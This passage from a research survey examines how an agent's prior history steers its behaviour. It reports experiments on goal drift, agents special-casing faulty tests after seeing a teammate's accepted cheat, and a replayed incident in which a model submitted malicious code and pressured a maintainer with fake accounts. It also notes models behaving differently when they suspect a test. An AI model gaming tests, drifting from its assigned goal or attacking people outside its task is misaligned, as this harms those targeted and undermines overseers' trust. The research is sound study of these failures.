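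Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they write a reasoning trace before answering, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. It isn't clear why. Training had rewarded these models for correct results, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. The program also removed their old traces, so they worked out each turn from scratch. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by running the same thinking model with its old traces kept and with them removed.

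Sinha and colleagues also changed only the context manager, so that Gemma 3 12B received just the most recent turns, and the model stayed accurate for longer. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. The same change could make the bakery's agent worse, since a shorter window would hide most of Hill's good record.

The evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that a similar build-up of errors was involved in about 20% of failures on one set of tasks, 33% on another and 48% on a third. They didn't edit those histories, so they can't say how many of the runs would have succeeded if the first mistake had been removed.

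### Goals that drift

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent keeps to a goal when its history favours a different one. They put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news articles and emails from investors that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

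The researchers compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. They ran every condition 20 times. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for an emissions goal. Drift depended partly on the prompt's wording, and all four models drifted much less when the prompt called the goal their "one and only goal". With that prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

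*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, the models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then gave them the transcript of a 30-round run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

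In another test, each model continued its own history. After it had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with thinking switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Many reports omit whether thinking was on, though it changed Sonnet's result.

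These scores don't measure the effect of the transcript alone, because a model that took over a run also inherited the fund's investments. Menon and colleagues based their score on how much money was in each kind of share. A model that invested all its new money correctly but didn't sell the old shares therefore still appeared to drift, and several models did this in a related test. GPT-5 mini drifted when the prompt didn't mention the old shares, but not when the prompt explicitly included them in the budget. A better test would pair the drifting transcript with fresh investments, and the old investments with a clean transcript. The takeover test also used only one GPT-4o mini run, and another run might have been easier or harder to recover from.

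### A teammate's accepted cheat

Vaid's experiments show how much a small edit to the history can change an agent's behaviour. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to write code that singled out test cases, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

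In most of the 17 experiments, agents could open a record of code that their teammates had submitted. Only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a cheat that the system had labelled as accepted. In another experiment, Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and the rate fell from 96% to 68%. Nothing else in the history changed, so the line caused the fall.

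Agents learn from the label that the system tolerates the cheat, and from the code how to do it. Both seem to affect whether they cheat. The code was identical in each version, so it can't explain the label's effect. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated. They had learned a method that passed the test, even though nothing in the record permitted them to use it.

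Vaid also tested whether the effect lasts after the context window is cleared. Agents first worked on a problem with either an accepted cheat in view or an empty record. They then received a new problem with an empty record.

| How the second problem began | After an accepted cheat | After an empty record |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 70% cheated | 32% cheated |
| With a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes | 39% cheated | 32% cheated |

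Most of the effect evidently came from the transcript, and the notes didn't preserve it. With 168 agents in each group, the seven-point difference in the second row is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 17 points. The carry-over also depends on the setting. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

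Vaid's fourth comparison used a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained the accepted cheat. The cheating therefore depended on both the record and the tendencies that training had given gpt-5.6-luna and, to varying degrees, the other OpenAI models.

### Replaying a security incident

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to investigate a history in which a model had already misbehaved. In July 2026 they were testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of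 the test in 9 of 43 runs. It had internet access and was running without the usual safeguards against hacking. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was a simulated person and part of the exercise. If this mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have prevented it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restoring the history at the point where the model was about to submit the code. The researchers condensed the transcript into a summary, as the original system did when its context window filled up, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then ran two branches from this history. In one, the model continued its task for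 up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access invented the results of its actions. In the other, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even after all 16, it went on to attack in every run. Attacks became rare only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", after which the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

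In the bakery, the equivalent would be an agent that calls Hill perfectly reliable and still orders from Marsh. The attack continued after the mistaken statement had disappeared from the model's answers, so the statement can't have sustained it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusions lean towards whatever lets it finish the task, though they say their evidence about the cause in training is indirect. They found that the model's invalid arguments always favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

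The history may also have contributed, since by then it contained a long record of preparing the attack. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often attacked when they continued from the same summary, even though they said when asked that this would cause harm. But in 100 new simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in none, and Mythos 5 in 60%. This suggests that some models will continue an attack that they would rarely start themselves. The scenarios also differ from the incident in other ways, so a more direct test would be to restart the same incident from several earlier points and record when each model begins to refuse.

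Most of these runs combined several edits, and the results are averages over different combinations. They show how the model responds as evidence accumulates, but not which statement had the most effect. The researchers would have to add one statement at a time to find that out.

### Confounds

A model may respond differently to its own transcript than to one it didn't write. In 48 of 84 cases, Vaid's agents copied cheats written by other agents, but they copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. They also copied the same cheat more often when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). An experimenter should therefore first check that the model behaves normally when it continues its own unedited transcript, and should write any edits in the style of the surrounding text. UK AISI runs "continuation" tests, which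 place a model in a history where earlier reasoning and actions show an intent to sabotage. These tests measure how a model responds to such a history, but not how often it would produce one.

Signs of a test can bias the result in either direction. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks its targets are simulated, or better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. In 89% of the new scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay because it treated the setting as simulated so often. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be under test. Newer Anthropic models suggested this much more often and also attacked less, so their better results may reflect either improved conduct or greater suspicion. An edit can also arouse suspicion if it contradicts the rest of the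 history. One control is to make a harmless edit of the same length and compare how often the reasoning traces mention a test.

Because sampling is random, comparing two single runs is nearly worthless. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully solve this. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, it reduced the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs to about 3 points when the model received the whole task at once, but left a gap of about 30 when the task came in pieces. The experimenter therefore has to compare rates over many runs, and the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A dozen runs of each version are enough to show a change from 4% to 94%, but reliably detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes almost 400 of each.

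Reasoning missing from the replayed history is the easiest confound to overlook. The bakery's saved messages might contain only "Order placed with Marsh", while the reasoning trace from week 10 contains the plan to use Marsh until Hill has hired another driver. If the replay leaves out the trace, the model may order from Hill again, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute the original orders to chance.

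Editing a fact can cause the same problem. Because some services now tie each trace to the text before it, changing "two days late" to "on time" may also remove every later trace. To separate the two effects, the experimenter needs three versions of the history: the original with its traces, the original without them, and the edited history without them. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the traces, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the late delivery once the traces are gone.
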